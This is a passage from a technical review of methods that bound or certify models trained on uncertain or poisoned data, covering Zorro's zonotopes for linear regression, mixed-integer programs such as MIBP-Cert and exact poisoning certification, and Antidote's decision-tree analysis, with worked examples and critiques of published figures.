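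Hu and colleagues show a range of 8,500 to 12,000 for the predicted savings of a person aged 70 with an income of 50,000. The range is meant to contain the prediction of every possible model, and they list two of these predictions, 9,000 and 11,500. But the coefficients printed for the second model give about 7,500, which is outside the range. At least one of the printed numbers must be wrong, so the example is best read as an illustration of the output.

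### Why uncertain features create products

For linear regression with squared error on $N$ examples, a full gradient step is

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{2\alpha}{N}\big(X^\top X\, w - X^\top y\big)$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ contains the labels. The labels occur once and nothing uncertain multiplies them if $X$ is exact. Uncertain features, however, multiply each other in $X^\top X$, and then multiply the weights, which already depend on the same features.

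In the three-point example, let the labels be exact and let the third input be $1 + 0.5\varepsilon$ instead of 1. The update becomes

$$w \leftarrow \Big(0.6 - \frac{\varepsilon}{15} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{60}\Big) w + \frac{14 + 2\varepsilon}{30}$$

The first step from 0 gives $0.467 + 0.067\varepsilon$. The second gives

$$w^{(2)} = 0.7467 + 0.0756\,\varepsilon - 0.0122\,\varepsilon^2 - 0.0011\,\varepsilon^3$$

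This is exact but no longer a zonotope, and every further step raises the highest power by two. With several uncertain entries, the formulas also contain products of different symbols. For the savings table, which has seven symbols, the formula for one weight could have up to 888,030 terms after ten steps.

Zorro keeps the formulas manageable with two kinds of over-approximation.

**Linearisation** replaces every product of symbols by a linear term. A square such as $\varepsilon^2$ lies between 0 and 1, so $0.5 + 0.5\mu$ covers it, where $\mu$ is a new symbol between $-1$ and 1. A cube, or a product of two different symbols, lies between $-1$ and 1, so a new symbol alone covers it. In the example, this gives

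$$w^{(2)} = 0.7406 + 0.0756\,\varepsilon + 0.0061\,\mu_1 + 0.0011\,\mu_2$$

The signs of the new coefficients don't matter, since each new symbol can be positive or negative. The following table compares the results after two steps.

| Method | Range of the weight | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.660 to 0.809 | 0.074 |
| Zonotope with linearisation | 0.658 to 0.823 | 0.083 |
| Intervals | 0.596 to 0.913 | 0.159 |

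The excess in the zonotope comes from treating $\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon^3$ as unrelated to $\varepsilon$.

**Order reduction** limits the number of symbols, because linearisation adds new ones in every step. A simple version keeps the important symbols and merges the rest into one new symbol for each weight. Suppose that a model has two weights:

$$w_1 = 1 + 0.3\varepsilon + 0.02\mu_1 + 0.01\mu_2, \qquad w_2 = 2 - 0.2\varepsilon + 0.02\mu_1 - 0.03\mu_2$$

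Merging $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ gives

$$w_1 = 1 + 0.3\varepsilon + 0.03\nu_1, \qquad w_2 = 2 - 0.2\varepsilon + 0.05\nu_2$$

The bounds on each weight stay the same, but the weights no longer share the small errors. For the input $(1, 1)$, the prediction is $w_1 + w_2$, and its radius rises from 0.16 to 0.18. Merging every symbol, including $\varepsilon$, would turn the zonotope into a box and raise the radius to 0.58. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the few symbols with large coefficients, and merging the others usually loosens the bounds only slightly.

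### Fixed points of the abstract update

Linearisation adds error at every step, and the accumulated error can make the zonotope grow without limit. Zhu and colleagues therefore look for a fixed point, a zonotope of weights that the abstract update returns unchanged. They prove a sufficient condition for a fixed point to exist and derive the fixed point in closed form.

The example with the uncertain input is small enough to work this out by hand. We look for a fixed point of the form

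$$w = c + d\,\varepsilon + r\,\nu$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the data and $\nu$ stands for all the over-approximation. We insert this into the update, linearise the products as before, merge all the new symbols into $\nu$, and require the result to have the same $c$, $d$ and $r$. The centre and the coefficient of $\varepsilon$ have to satisfy

$$49c + 4d = 56, \qquad c + 6d = 1$$

so $c = 1.145$ and $d = -0.024$. The remaining condition is

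$$r = 0.683\,r + 0.0091$$

which gives $r = 0.029$. The factor 0.683 consists of 0.6 from the ordinary update and 0.083 from the products of $\nu$ with the uncertain input. The constant 0.0091 is the error that linearisation adds in each step.

The fixed point covers weights from 1.092 to 1.198, while the true optima range from 1.103 to 1.171. The bounds from interval training widen without limit here.

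Retraining only on the extreme input values would miss part of the true range. Inputs of 0.5 and 1.5 lead to optimal weights of 1.143 and 1.103, but the largest optimal weight, 1.171, comes from an input of about 0.85. The recorded input leads to an optimal weight of 1.167, which also isn't between the weights for the two extremes.

In this example, the fixed point exists because the factor on $r$ is below 1. If the input could be off by up to 2 instead of 0.5, the factor would be 1.13, and the zonotope would diverge even though ordinary training converges on every possible dataset. A smaller learning rate would not help, because it scales down the shrinking of old errors and the new products by the same proportion.

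More records with exact features would help, because they add exact terms to $X^\top X$ while the uncertain part stays the same. A ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|^2$ to the loss, has a similar effect, but it also changes the model by pulling the weights towards zero.

With many weights, the same calculation gives a system of linear equations, which Hu and colleagues say Zorro solves efficiently. They also say that solving for the fixed point directly avoids the errors that accumulate over repeated abstract steps. In the one-weight example, the repeated steps converge to the same fixed point, so solving for it directly only saves computation.

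### Why a fixed point covers all optimal models

Parameter bounds after $T$ steps apply only to models trained for $T$ steps from the same starting values. A fixed point gives a different guarantee, which follows from soundness.

Choosing one possible dataset sets the values of all the data symbols, which restricts the fixed point to a smaller set of weights. In the example, an input of 1.5 means $\varepsilon = 1$, so this set runs from 1.092 to 1.150. Because the abstract update is sound and returns the same zonotope, an ordinary gradient step on this dataset keeps any weight from the set inside it, so a training run that starts in the set never leaves it.

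With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent on the squared error converges to an optimum. The zonotope includes its boundary, so it contains the limit of the run and, if the dataset has only one optimum, that optimum. The same argument works for every other possible dataset, so the zonotope contains all the optimal models.

The guarantee holds for any training method that reaches the optimum of the same loss, whatever the starting values or the order of examples. This includes solving for the weights directly, without gradient descent.

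The guarantee doesn't cover a run that stops early. In the example, the recorded data gives a weight of 0.747 after two steps, below the fixed point's lower bound of 1.092. A user who stops after a set number of steps needs the zonotope for that step instead.

The argument also needs a unique optimum. When a table has more features than rows, many weight vectors minimise the squared error, and a run that starts outside the fixed point may converge to an optimum that the fixed point doesn't contain. A ridge penalty solves this problem too, because the penalised loss has exactly one optimum.

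### Predictions of medical charges

Hu and colleagues test Zorro on a US dataset of 1,338 people, using personal and family data to predict health insurance charges on an annual scale, between \$1,000 and \$60,000. Zorro trains the zonotope of models on data with missing values and computes a range of predictions for each person in the test set. Hu and colleagues assume an error of up to \$250 is acceptable.

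The range is \$225 wide for a 25-year-old with a body mass index (BMI) of 32.23, so every possible model gives nearly the same answer. For an 18-year-old with a BMI of 37.29, it is \$590 wide. A hospital or insurer could use the model's prediction for the first person, but collect more data or ask an expert before relying on the prediction for the second.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to BMI, whose weight is more uncertain than the weight for age. But the second person's BMI is only 16% higher, while their range is 2.6 times as wide. If the model used BMI as recorded, most of the difference would have to come from other features or from errors shared between weights. If the software first subtracted each feature's average, as many pipelines do, the two BMI values would differ much more in relative terms.

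For a test set, Zorro reports the robustness ratio, the share of people whose range is no wider than a chosen limit. The software also plots this share against the limit, so users can find the result for the limit they consider acceptable.

The limit on the range's width depends on which prediction the user reports. If the user reports the prediction of one model trained on cleaned data, the range must be at most \$250 wide to ensure an error of at most \$250 relative to the model for the true dataset. The midpoint of the range is at most half the width from the true-dataset model's prediction, so a user who reports midpoints can accept ranges up to \$500 wide. The 18-year-old's range is too wide in either case.

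Zorro can also show the formula for each weight, with symbols from the data in red and symbols from over-approximation in green. This is useful when a weight's range is too wide. If the red terms are large, the missing values affect the model, and filling in the entries with the largest coefficients will narrow the range most. If the green terms dominate, the model may be much more stable than the bounds suggest, and a more precise method could prove it.

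### What stands in the way for neural networks

The update for linear regression contains only sums and products. A neural network also applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which doesn't always turn a zonotope into another zonotope. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), which is about checking networks after training, describes the usual solution. If the sign of ReLU's input is certain, no over-approximation is needed. Otherwise, a slightly larger zonotope encloses the result.

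For example, let a neuron's value before ReLU be $1 + 2\varepsilon$, which lies between $-1$ and 3. A standard enclosure of the output is

$$1.125 + 1.5\,\varepsilon + 0.375\,\nu$$

This keeps the connection to $\varepsilon$, but its lower bound is $-0.75$, even though ReLU never returns a negative number. Interval arithmetic gives the exact range from 0 to 3 but loses the connection to $\varepsilon$.

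Training repeats this for every example in every step, and the backward pass also uses the slope of ReLU, which becomes $0.5 + 0.5\nu$, with a new symbol $\nu$, if the sign is uncertain. With 50 hidden neurons and batches of 1,000 examples, ReLU and its slope could add as many as 100,000 new symbols per step. Each layer also multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values, and linearising these products adds more symbols.

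The data alone can require too many symbols. If every pixel in 60,000 images of 784 pixels has its own error, the dataset has 47 million symbols. A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons and ten outputs has 39,760 parameters, so the matrix $G$ would have about 1.9 trillion entries and take up 7.5 terabytes in single precision. Order reduction can shrink the matrix, but merging everything into one symbol per parameter reduces the method to interval training.

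Polynomial zonotopes avoid some of the loss from linearisation because they keep products of symbols. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) uses them for networks on analog chips, whose behaviour varies with the manufacturing process. One of the networks has 30 inputs, hidden layers of 8 and 16 neurons, and one output. These networks are already trained, however, and during training the degree of the products would rise with every step.

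The argument about fixed points doesn't carry over to neural networks either, because their loss usually has many optima. A region that training can't leave would cover only the runs that enter it, and a run from a different start could produce a model outside it.

Later work on Zorro still uses linear models, including the demonstration by Hu and colleagues and Glavic's *How to Bake an Uncertainty Pie* (2025), which presents the method for training and inference. Other researchers use zonotopes while training neural networks, but for a different purpose. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a single network and verifies it at the same time, so that the network can be used to prove a physical system safe. Zorro instead bounds the models from all possible datasets.

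Zonotopes can still be useful for a network if it has a linear output and only its last layer is trained, with squared error. Training is then an ordinary linear regression on the outputs of the frozen layers. If only the labels are uncertain, the zonotope for the last layer's weights is exact, however deep the frozen part is. Uncertain inputs would first have to pass through the frozen ReLUs, which adds over-approximation once per example rather than at every training step.

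## Tightening the bounds with mixed-integer optimisation

Interval and zonotope methods bound training one operation at a time, and almost every operation can add over-approximation. Another approach is to write the training run as constraints and use an optimisation solver to find the smallest and largest value each parameter can take. These constraints can describe training exactly, including the ReLUs and the limit on the number of changed points. But the resulting problems are NP-hard, and researchers have so far solved them only for small models and small datasets.

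### Training as a list of constraints

A mixed-integer program has continuous variables, whole-number variables, constraints that link them, and one quantity to minimise or maximise. Here, every number that could differ between possible datasets becomes a variable.

The data comes first. Each example $i$ has a binary variable $s_i$, which is 1 if the example may differ from the record and 0 otherwise. For bounded changes to at most $n$ examples, the constraints are

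$$x_i - \epsilon s_i \le \tilde x_i \le x_i + \epsilon s_i, \qquad \sum_i s_i \le n, \qquad s_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

When $s_i = 0$, the possible value $\tilde x_i$ must equal the recorded $x_i$. For label flips between 0 and 1, the possible label $\tilde y_i$ is binary, and it must equal the recorded label when $s_i = 0$. For removal, Sosnin and colleagues multiply each example's gradient by $1 - s_i$ and divide by the number of examples that remain. For replacement, they add $n$ new examples whose features may take any value within fixed limits. Those limits keep the gradients finite, so replacement doesn't need clipping.

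The one-neuron network $f(x) = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ from earlier can illustrate the rest. Again let $w$ lie in $[1, 3]$, $v$ in $[1, 2]$ and $x$ in $[-1, 2]$, with an exact label of 4 and squared error. The value before the ReLU is $\hat z = wx$, which lies between $-3$ and 6. A binary variable $a$ records whether the neuron is active:

$$z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \hat z + 3(1 - a), \qquad 0 \le z \le 6a, \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

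If $a = 1$, the first two constraints force $z = \hat z$. If $a = 0$, the last one forces $z = 0$, and the first then requires $\hat z \le 0$. This is a big-M encoding, named after the large constants (here 3 and 6) that switch a constraint off. The AGT paper gives the second constraint as $z \le \hat z - Ma$, which no active neuron can satisfy, so implementations should use the form above.

The variable $a$ is also the slope of the ReLU, so the backward pass can reuse it. With a learning rate of 0.01, the remaining constraints for $w$ are

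$$\hat y = vz, \qquad g = 2(\hat y - 4), \qquad p = gv, \qquad q = ax, \qquad \delta = pq, \qquad w' = w - 0.01\,\delta$$

Most of these constraints are bilinear, meaning they multiply two variables. In test-time verification the weights are fixed, so $wx$ would be linear. The helper variables $p$ and $q$ split the longer product $g \cdot v \cdot a \cdot x$ into pairs, because solvers accept products of only two variables.

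Minimising and then maximising $w'$ under all these constraints gives new bounds of $[1, 3.03]$ for $w$, compared with $[0.36, 3.32]$ from interval arithmetic. Most of the improvement comes from including the update in the program, because the largest gradients occur only when $w$ is large and the program preserves this relationship. Subtracting the exact range of the gradient, $[-8, 64]$, from $w$ as an interval would still give $[0.36, 3.08]$.

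A model with $m$ parameters needs $2m$ such solves, all with the same constraints. Squared error and hinge loss fit into the program exactly, but cross-entropy doesn't because it contains exponentials. For such functions, Lorenz and colleagues suggest bounds made of straight lines. For example, the sigmoid lies between $0.25x + 0.48$ and $0.25x + 0.5$ when $x$ is from 0 to 1.

### How a solver finds the extremes

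To maximise $w'$, a solver first relaxes the program by letting each binary variable take any value from 0 to 1 and replacing each product with linear constraints. The maximum of this easier problem can't be below the true one, so it gives an upper limit, called the dual bound. The solver then splits the problem, for example into the cases $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ or into two halves of the range of $w$, and relaxes each part. It drops any part whose dual bound is below the value of the best solution found so far. Once the dual bound equals the best solution's value, that value is the exact maximum.

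If the solver stops early, the dual bound is still sound, so it can serve as the parameter's upper bound. The value of the best solution found by then may be too low, because the solver might have found a larger one later.

The standard linear replacement for a product $c = ab$ is the McCormick envelope. If $a$ lies in $[a_L, a_U]$ and $b$ in $[b_L, b_U]$, it consists of four constraints:

$$c \ge a_L b + a\,b_L - a_L b_L, \qquad c \ge a_U b + a\,b_U - a_U b_U$$

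$$c \le a_L b + a\,b_U - a_L b_U, \qquad c \le a_U b + a\,b_L - a_U b_L$$

The first follows from $(a - a_L)(b - b_L) \ge 0$, since neither factor can be negative, and the others follow in the same way. For $w$ in $[1, 3]$ and $x$ in $[-1, 2]$, the centres are 2 and 0.5. Their product is 1, but the envelope allows anything from $-0.5$ to 2.5. This error of 1.5 is the largest possible for these ranges and equals the product of the two radii. If both radii were 0.1, the error would be at most 0.01. The envelope is exact when either factor is at an end of its range, so it is exact for a product with a binary factor as long as that factor stays binary.

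### What each relaxation gives up

Sosnin and colleagues compare the exact program with three relaxed ones:

| Program | Binary variables | Products | What it wrongly allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (MIQCP) | kept | exact | nothing |
| Mixed-integer linear (MILP) | kept | McCormick | products that don't match their factors |
| Quadratic (QCP) | any value from 0 to 1 | exact | half-changed points and half-active neurons |
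| Linear (LP) | any value from 0 to 1 | McCormick | both kinds of error |

With fractional choices, a limit of one flipped label also permits two half-flipped labels, or the same total change spread over even more points. For the neuron above, a fractional $a$ lets the output reach 2 when $\hat z = 0$, although the true output is 0. If the constants were both 100 instead of 3 and 6, the output could reach 50. The constants therefore need to be as small as possible, and in practice they come from interval bounds on the same training run.

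Like the exact program, the quadratic program is hard to solve, because its exact products make it non-convex. Only the linear program can be solved in polynomial time.

Replacing products also makes the program larger. For $L$ layers of $W$ neurons, trained for $T$ steps on batches of $B$ examples, the exact program has on the order of $WLBT$ binary variables, plus one for each example in the dataset. It also has about $W^2LT + WLBT$ continuous variables for the network. The McCormick version needs a separate variable for every product, about $W^2LBT$ in total. With two layers of 20 neurons, batches of 100 and 14 steps, that is about 1.1 million variables, compared with about 67,000 continuous variables for the network in the exact program.

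### Three designs

The published methods differ mainly in how much of the training run a single program covers. In MIBP-Cert (Lorenz et al., NeurIPS 2025; first version titled *BiCert*, 2024), each program covers one step. In AGT, each covers several consecutive steps or the whole run. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp et al., 2026) puts the whole run and the evaluation on test data into one program.

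| | MIBP-Cert | AGT programs | Exact program (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | one step | a window or the whole run | the whole run and the test |
| Permitted changes | any linear, bilinear, logical or whole-number rule | bounded change, removal, replacement | bounded change, replacement |
| Models tested | small ReLU networks, such as one hidden layer of 30 neurons | linear, 10 parameters | linear, up to 10 features |
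| Solving time | 19 s per pass over 100 points | 3,240 s for 14 steps on 128 points | limit of 3,600 s per problem |

All three groups of tests used the commercial solver Gurobi, but on different machines and tasks, so the times are only a rough guide.

### One step at a time: MIBP-Cert

MIBP-Cert solves one training step exactly, keeps a lower and an upper bound for each parameter, and starts the next step's program from those bounds. Lorenz and colleagues illustrate the gain over interval arithmetic with a network that has two inputs in $[0, 2]$. Its two hidden neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and its output is the second minus the first. Interval arithmetic gives an output range of $[-4, 2]$, while the true range is $[-4, 0]$.

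This matters for the backward pass because, with the hinge loss and a label of 1, an example has no effect on training if its output is above 1. The interval bounds include outputs above 1, which the exact bounds rule out.

Lorenz and colleagues compared certified accuracy on Two-Moons, with the same perturbation model as in the FullCert tests:

| Method | $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | $\epsilon = 0.001$ | $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
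|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert | 83.9% | 82.2% | 71.5% |
| AGT with intervals and CROWN | 83.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% |
| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

The exact steps don't help at the two smaller radii, because over-approximation hardly affects the predictions there. At 0.01, MIBP-Cert keeps nearly all of its accuracy, while the others lose more than 10 points. The FullCert figures come from the earlier paper, which used 1,000 training points instead of 100, so the methods weren't compared under quite the same conditions.

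The paper also claims that MIBP-Cert is much more stable across random seeds than FullCert, with standard deviations printed as 0.05 to 0.06 against 3.6 to 11.2. MIBP-Cert's figures can't all be percentage points. With 200 test points, the accuracy of each run is a multiple of 0.5%, so an average such as 83.3% requires a standard deviation larger than 0.05. If the figures are fractions, they mean 5 to 6 percentage points, which is lower than FullCert's standard deviation at the largest radius but slightly higher at the other two.

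On other small datasets, the advantage varies. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per patient, certified accuracy rose from 83% to 94% at a radius of 0.001 and from 38% to 51% at 0.01. On a two-species version of the Iris flower data, it rose from 88% to 100% at a radius of 0.1 and from 20% to 40% at 0.3. With all three species, the gain was 4 points, or one flower in a test set of 25.

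MIBP-Cert also accepts perturbation models that the other methods can't express, such as the missing answers and reporting bias in the health survey described earlier.

Running time rises quickly with network size. At a radius of 0.01, the first pass over the Two-Moons data took 0.75 seconds with five hidden neurons, 4.8 seconds with 20 and 27.7 seconds with 30. Six layers of five neurons, which have about as many parameters as one hidden layer of 30, took 22.1 seconds. Later passes take longer because the parameter bounds are wider. With 20 neurons and a radius of only 0.0001, the average over five passes was 19 seconds, while interval methods took a few hundredths of a second.

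The size of the perturbation can matter even more, because a larger radius leaves more neurons whose state is uncertain. Each step has about $(n + k)b$ binary variables, for $n$ neurons, $k$ classes and a batch of $b$ examples. With 20 neurons, two classes and a batch of 100, that is 2,200. The next table shows how many branches the solver explored in the first two steps.

| Batch size | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
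|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 36 |
| 100 | 116 | 174,552 |

These counts are far below the theoretical limit of $2^{2{,}200}$ for one step, but they grew more than 40,000-fold when both the batch size and the radius increased tenfold.

### The half-moons test

Sosnin and colleagues ran the most informative comparison on a task small enough to check by brute force. They generated 128 points in two half-moon shapes and expanded each point's two coordinates into nine features, which were all their powers and products up to the third degree. They trained a linear classifier with ten parameters and hinge loss for seven passes in batches of 64, for 14 steps in total. At most one training label could be flipped.

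The table gives the total width of the bounds over all ten parameters, followed by the solving time in seconds (in brackets). For windows shorter than the whole run, each program starts from the box that the previous one produced. Intervals gave a total width of 339.7 in 2.2 seconds.

| Steps per program | Linear | Quadratic | Mixed-integer linear | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 311.3 (66) | 296.4 (4,418) | 207.5 (355) | 198.5 (290) |
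| 3 | 275.4 (59.7) | 244.8 (28,954) | 78.2 (37,849) | 79.0 (54,192) |
| 5 | 243.7 (85.5) | 233.5 (30,689) | 55.8 (58,724) | 52.2 (54,634) |
| 7 | 228.5 (105) | 220.7 (25,170) | 65.5 (66,705) | 65.1 (67,847) |
| 14 (whole run) | 207.7 (157) | 201.9 (33,157) | 16.6 (9,020) | 15.3 (3,240) |

The exact mixed-integer program for the whole training run gave bounds 22 times narrower than interval bounds, but took nearly 1,500 times as long. To check them, Sosnin and colleagues retrained the model with each label flipped in turn. For every parameter, one flip reached the lower bound and another reached the upper bound, so the bounds on each individual parameter cannot be tightened.

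Those 128 training runs are enough to get the answer for one flip, but enumeration soon becomes infeasible with more flips.

The linear program for the whole run took 157 seconds and gave a width of 207.7, about as good as solving each step exactly. The quadratic program reduced the width only slightly further and took 200 times as long, so it was the worst choice here. Keeping the binary variables made by far the largest difference. This makes sense here because, with exact features and flipped labels, every product in the program has a binary factor, and the McCormick envelope is exact for such products. The mixed-integer linear program should therefore match the exact one. It nearly does, but the paper doesn't explain the remaining difference.

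### Why solving step by step loses so much

Solving an exact program for each step reduced the width from 339.7 to 198.5, which is still 13 times the width from a single program for the whole run. Each step was exact, so all the remaining excess came from replacing the reachable set with a box between steps.

A box ignores correlations between parameters. Suppose a linear model has three standardised inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.9, and is trained on the full dataset at each step with mean squared error and a learning rate of 0.05. If each weight starts within $r$ of some value and the data add no further uncertainty, the exact radius after 14 steps is $1.2r$. One-step programs multiply the radius by 1.08 in each step and give $2.9r$, while intervals multiply it by 1.28 and give $32r$. The half-moons model is prone to the same problem because powers of the same coordinate are strongly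 correlated.

The example also contradicts Lorenz and colleagues' theoretical claim that MIBP-Cert's exact steps prevent divergence on a convex loss. They argue that each gradient step brings every possible set of weights closer to its optimum. That is true, but the smallest box around the new weights can still be larger than the old box. In the example, the box grows by 8% per step without limit. This can't happen with a single weight, and Lorenz and colleagues saw no divergence in their experiments, which typically ran for only 5 to 10 passes.

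Each one-step program can also change different points, just as each interval step of AGT can. Take the three points $(1, 1)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 2)$ once more, but now train on one point per step, in this order, with a learning rate of 0.1. The weight after three steps is

$$w = 0.032\,y_1 + 0.32\,y_2 + 0.2\,y_3$$

If one label may be off by 0.5, the weight can move by at most $0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.16$. One-step programs allow an error in each of the three labels and give a bound of $0.016 + 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.276$, while intervals give 0.556. A program for the whole run uses the same variables $s_i$ in every step, so it enforces the limit of one wrong label across the whole dataset.

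### Why a longer window can be worse

In the half-moons test, windows of seven steps gave wider bounds than windows of five, although a longer window keeps more connections. The likely cause is the limit of 3,600 seconds per solve. A solver that hits the limit returns the dual bound, which may be far from the true extreme, and the next window starts from the resulting wider box. In the rows for three steps, the exact program gave slightly wider bounds than its relaxation, which can't happen if all the solves finish.

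The program for the whole run was much faster than those for shorter windows. All 20 of its solves together took less than the time limit for one, so all of them must have finished. The speed is probably due to training starting from known parameters. The choice of flipped label then determines every later value, so the solver has only 129 cases to consider, including the one without a flip. A later window starts from a ten-dimensional box, and the solver has to consider every point in it.

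This advantage would shrink as the number of permitted changes grew. A user with limited time should therefore try several window lengths and combine the final bounds, as with IBP and CROWN.

### From tight parameters to tight predictions

Even when each parameter's bounds are exact, the predictions can have slack. Suppose that training produces the weights

$$w_1 = 1 + 0.3t, \qquad w_2 = 2 - 0.3t$$

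for some $t$ between $-1$ and 1 that depends on the data. For the input $(1, 1)$, every possible model predicts exactly 3. The parameter bounds are $[0.7, 1.3]$ and $[1.7, 2.3]$, and from these alone the prediction could be anywhere from 2.4 to 3.6.

In the half-moons test, this effect left a small gap. Sosnin and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of all the models trained with one flipped label, together with the region where the exact parameter bounds guarantee the prediction. Some points near the boundary had no guarantee even though all the models agreed on them.

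A polytope can close the gap. The solver minimises and maximises chosen combinations of parameters as well as single ones, and each result adds a flat face to the region. In the example, the minimum and maximum of $w_1 + w_2$ are both 3. These faces also tighten the bounds for other inputs. For $(1, 2)$, the prediction $w_1 + 2w_2$ ranges over $[4.1, 5.9]$ in the box and $[4.7, 5.3]$ in the polytope, which is the exact range.

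For a linear model, the best combination of parameters to bound for a given test input is the prediction itself. Maximising and minimising it over the whole training run gives its exact range in two solves, without parameter bounds. This takes less computation than a box if the user cares about fewer test inputs than the model has parameters. For many inputs, a polytope with a limited number of faces is more practical.

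In a network with hidden layers, the prediction isn't a linear function of the parameters, so even a polytope with many faces can leave a gap. To close it, the program must also include the forward pass for the test input. MIBP-Cert encodes this pass only after training, when it lets the parameters vary freely within their final box and minimises the difference between the outputs for two classes. This avoids comparing each class at its own worst case, but it can't remove the slack in the box.

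### The exact method of 2026

The mixed-integer program by Sosnin and colleagues includes the entire training run and the forward pass for every test point. A binary variable for each test point records the predicted class, and the solver maximises the number of errors. It returns the most damaging permitted dataset and a proof that no other permitted dataset causes more errors.

This number from the exact program is the accuracy of the worst model, which can be higher than certified accuracy as defined earlier, the share of test points that every model classifies correctly. Suppose only one label can be flipped, and one flip makes the model misclassify test point A while a different flip makes it misclassify test point B. Certified accuracy counts both points as failures, even though no single model gets both wrong.

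Sosnin and colleagues call the method the first sound and complete one for data poisoning of models trained by gradient descent. This claim holds only if the random seed is fixed and the solver runs to the end. Even then, the results are exact only up to numerical tolerance, because such solvers use floating-point numbers and accept tiny violations of the constraints. The formulation includes ReLU networks, but all the tests used linear models. The closest earlier work they cite covers wrong labels in graph neural networks, and its guarantees are exact only for an idealised network of infinite width.

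For a half-moons dataset with 100 training points, the solver proved the worst case within an hour for up to five flipped labels. With more flips, it returned only a sound bound. In a diabetes regression dataset, the attacker could shift up to 50 of the 320 labels by at most 0.5 each. The worst attack on the training loss made the loss oscillate instead of settling. Existing incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy in all these settings, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small datasets.

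They also developed several techniques to speed up the solver:

- **Searching for attacks by retraining.** Once the changes to the data are fixed, ordinary training determines everything else. A graphics processor can therefore retrain many candidate models at once and pass the most damaging dataset to the solver.
- **Tightening the constants for the test outputs.** Bounding each of the 20 outputs in the Iris test separately would take 40 difficult solves. Instead, the method adds one auxiliary input that can equal any of the test points, and bounds its output with two solves.
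- **Separating new points from recorded ones.** If any point may be replaced, every input could take any value, which makes all the constants large. The method keeps the recorded points as they are, adds $n$ free points, and swaps their gradients in the update.

In a test where an attacker could replace eight of 80 Iris flowers, the last two techniques tightened the dual bound faster but hardly helped to find better attacks. The search by retraining found strong attacks quickly, and the combination greatly reduced the time to a proof.

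For label flips, the search alone can also prove the worst case if it tries every combination. Sosnin and colleagues say this is realistic for up to about four flips. With 100 labels, there are 3.9 million ways to flip exactly four and 75 million ways to flip five, so retraining on every combination could also produce most of the exact half-moons results. The diabetes and Iris tests are stronger evidence for the mixed-integer program, because the changes there are real-valued and cannot be enumerated.

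## Decision trees and regression without gradient descent

Gradient descent is hard to bound because over-approximation can accumulate at every step. Some learners need far fewer steps. A decision tree of depth 2 classifies an input with two splits, and a single formula solves least-squares regression. When labels are uncertain, the formula gives exact prediction ranges with little computation. Trees are harder to bound because removing one training point can make the learner choose a different split.

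### How a tree learner chooses its splits

A decision tree classifies an input by applying a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether $x \le 10$. Each test splits the training points into two groups. The tree predicts the majority class of the training points in the last group the input reaches.

The learner picks the question that leaves the two groups least mixed. Drews and colleagues measure this with the Gini impurity. If $p$ is the share of one of two classes, the impurity is

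$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p$$

which is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix. A split's score is the size of each group times its impurity, added over both groups, and the lowest score wins. The learner then splits each group again until the tree reaches its maximum depth.

The toy dataset of 13 points mentioned earlier looks like this, with the two classes written as plus and minus:

| Value of $x$ | 0 | 1 to 3 | 4 | 7 to 10 | 11 to 14 |
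|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | − | + | − | + | − |

The best split is $x \le 10$. It leaves seven positives and two negatives on one side and four negatives on the other, for a score of 3.1. The split $x \le 11$ scores 4.2. (The paper prints 3.2, which doesn't match its own formula.)

### Learning from a set of training sets

Drews and colleagues assume that an attacker has added up to $n$ points, so the clean dataset could be the recorded one with any $n$ or fewer points removed. Antidote represents all these possible datasets by the pair $\langle T, n \rangle$, where $T$ is the recorded training set. Because the learner's choices depend on counts, Antidote can bound those choices without listing the datasets.

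Take the ten points with $x \le 11$, seven positive and three negative, and let $n = 2$. The positive share is lowest when two positives go and highest when two negatives go:

$$\left[\frac{5}{8},\ \frac{7}{8}\right] = [0.625,\ 0.875]$$

Plain interval arithmetic divides $[5, 7]$ positives by $[8, 10]$ points and gives $[0.5, 0.875]$. The lower end is impossible, because removing two positives also removes two points from the total. Antidote uses the exact range, which matters at $n = 3$. The positives then make up at least 4/7 of the points, but plain interval arithmetic only guarantees 4/10, which is less than the 3/7 the negatives might have.

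The impurity calculation uses ordinary interval arithmetic, so the dependency problem occurs again. For $n = 2$, the true impurity lies between 0.22 and 0.47, but the computed range is $[0.16, 0.66]$, which extends past 0.5, the highest impurity possible for a group with two classes.

Antidote next computes an interval for the score of every split. It finds the lowest upper bound and keeps each split whose lower bound doesn't exceed that bound, because any of these splits could be the best on some possible dataset. With $n = 2$, the score of $x \le 10$ lies in $[0, 5.14]$ and that of $x \le 11$ in $[1.25, 6.56]$, so Antidote keeps both.

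All 12 possible splits of the toy dataset remain candidates. One of them, $x \le 4$, puts the input 5 in a group of four positives and four negatives, so the result for that input is "don't know". Yet Drews and colleagues point out that $x \le 10$ remains a best split whichever two points are missing, and the input 5 would always be classified as positive. Two out of 13 points is a large share to remove, and the score intervals are much narrower when $n$ is a small fraction of the data.

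After the split, Antidote follows only the branch that the test input takes, so it doesn't have to represent a set of whole trees. If the split is $x \le 10$ and the input is 4, it continues with the nine points with $x \le 10$ and still allows for two removals, since both removed points could be in this group. The prediction is guaranteed if the same class wins in every final group. However, each test input needs its own run.

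### One group or many

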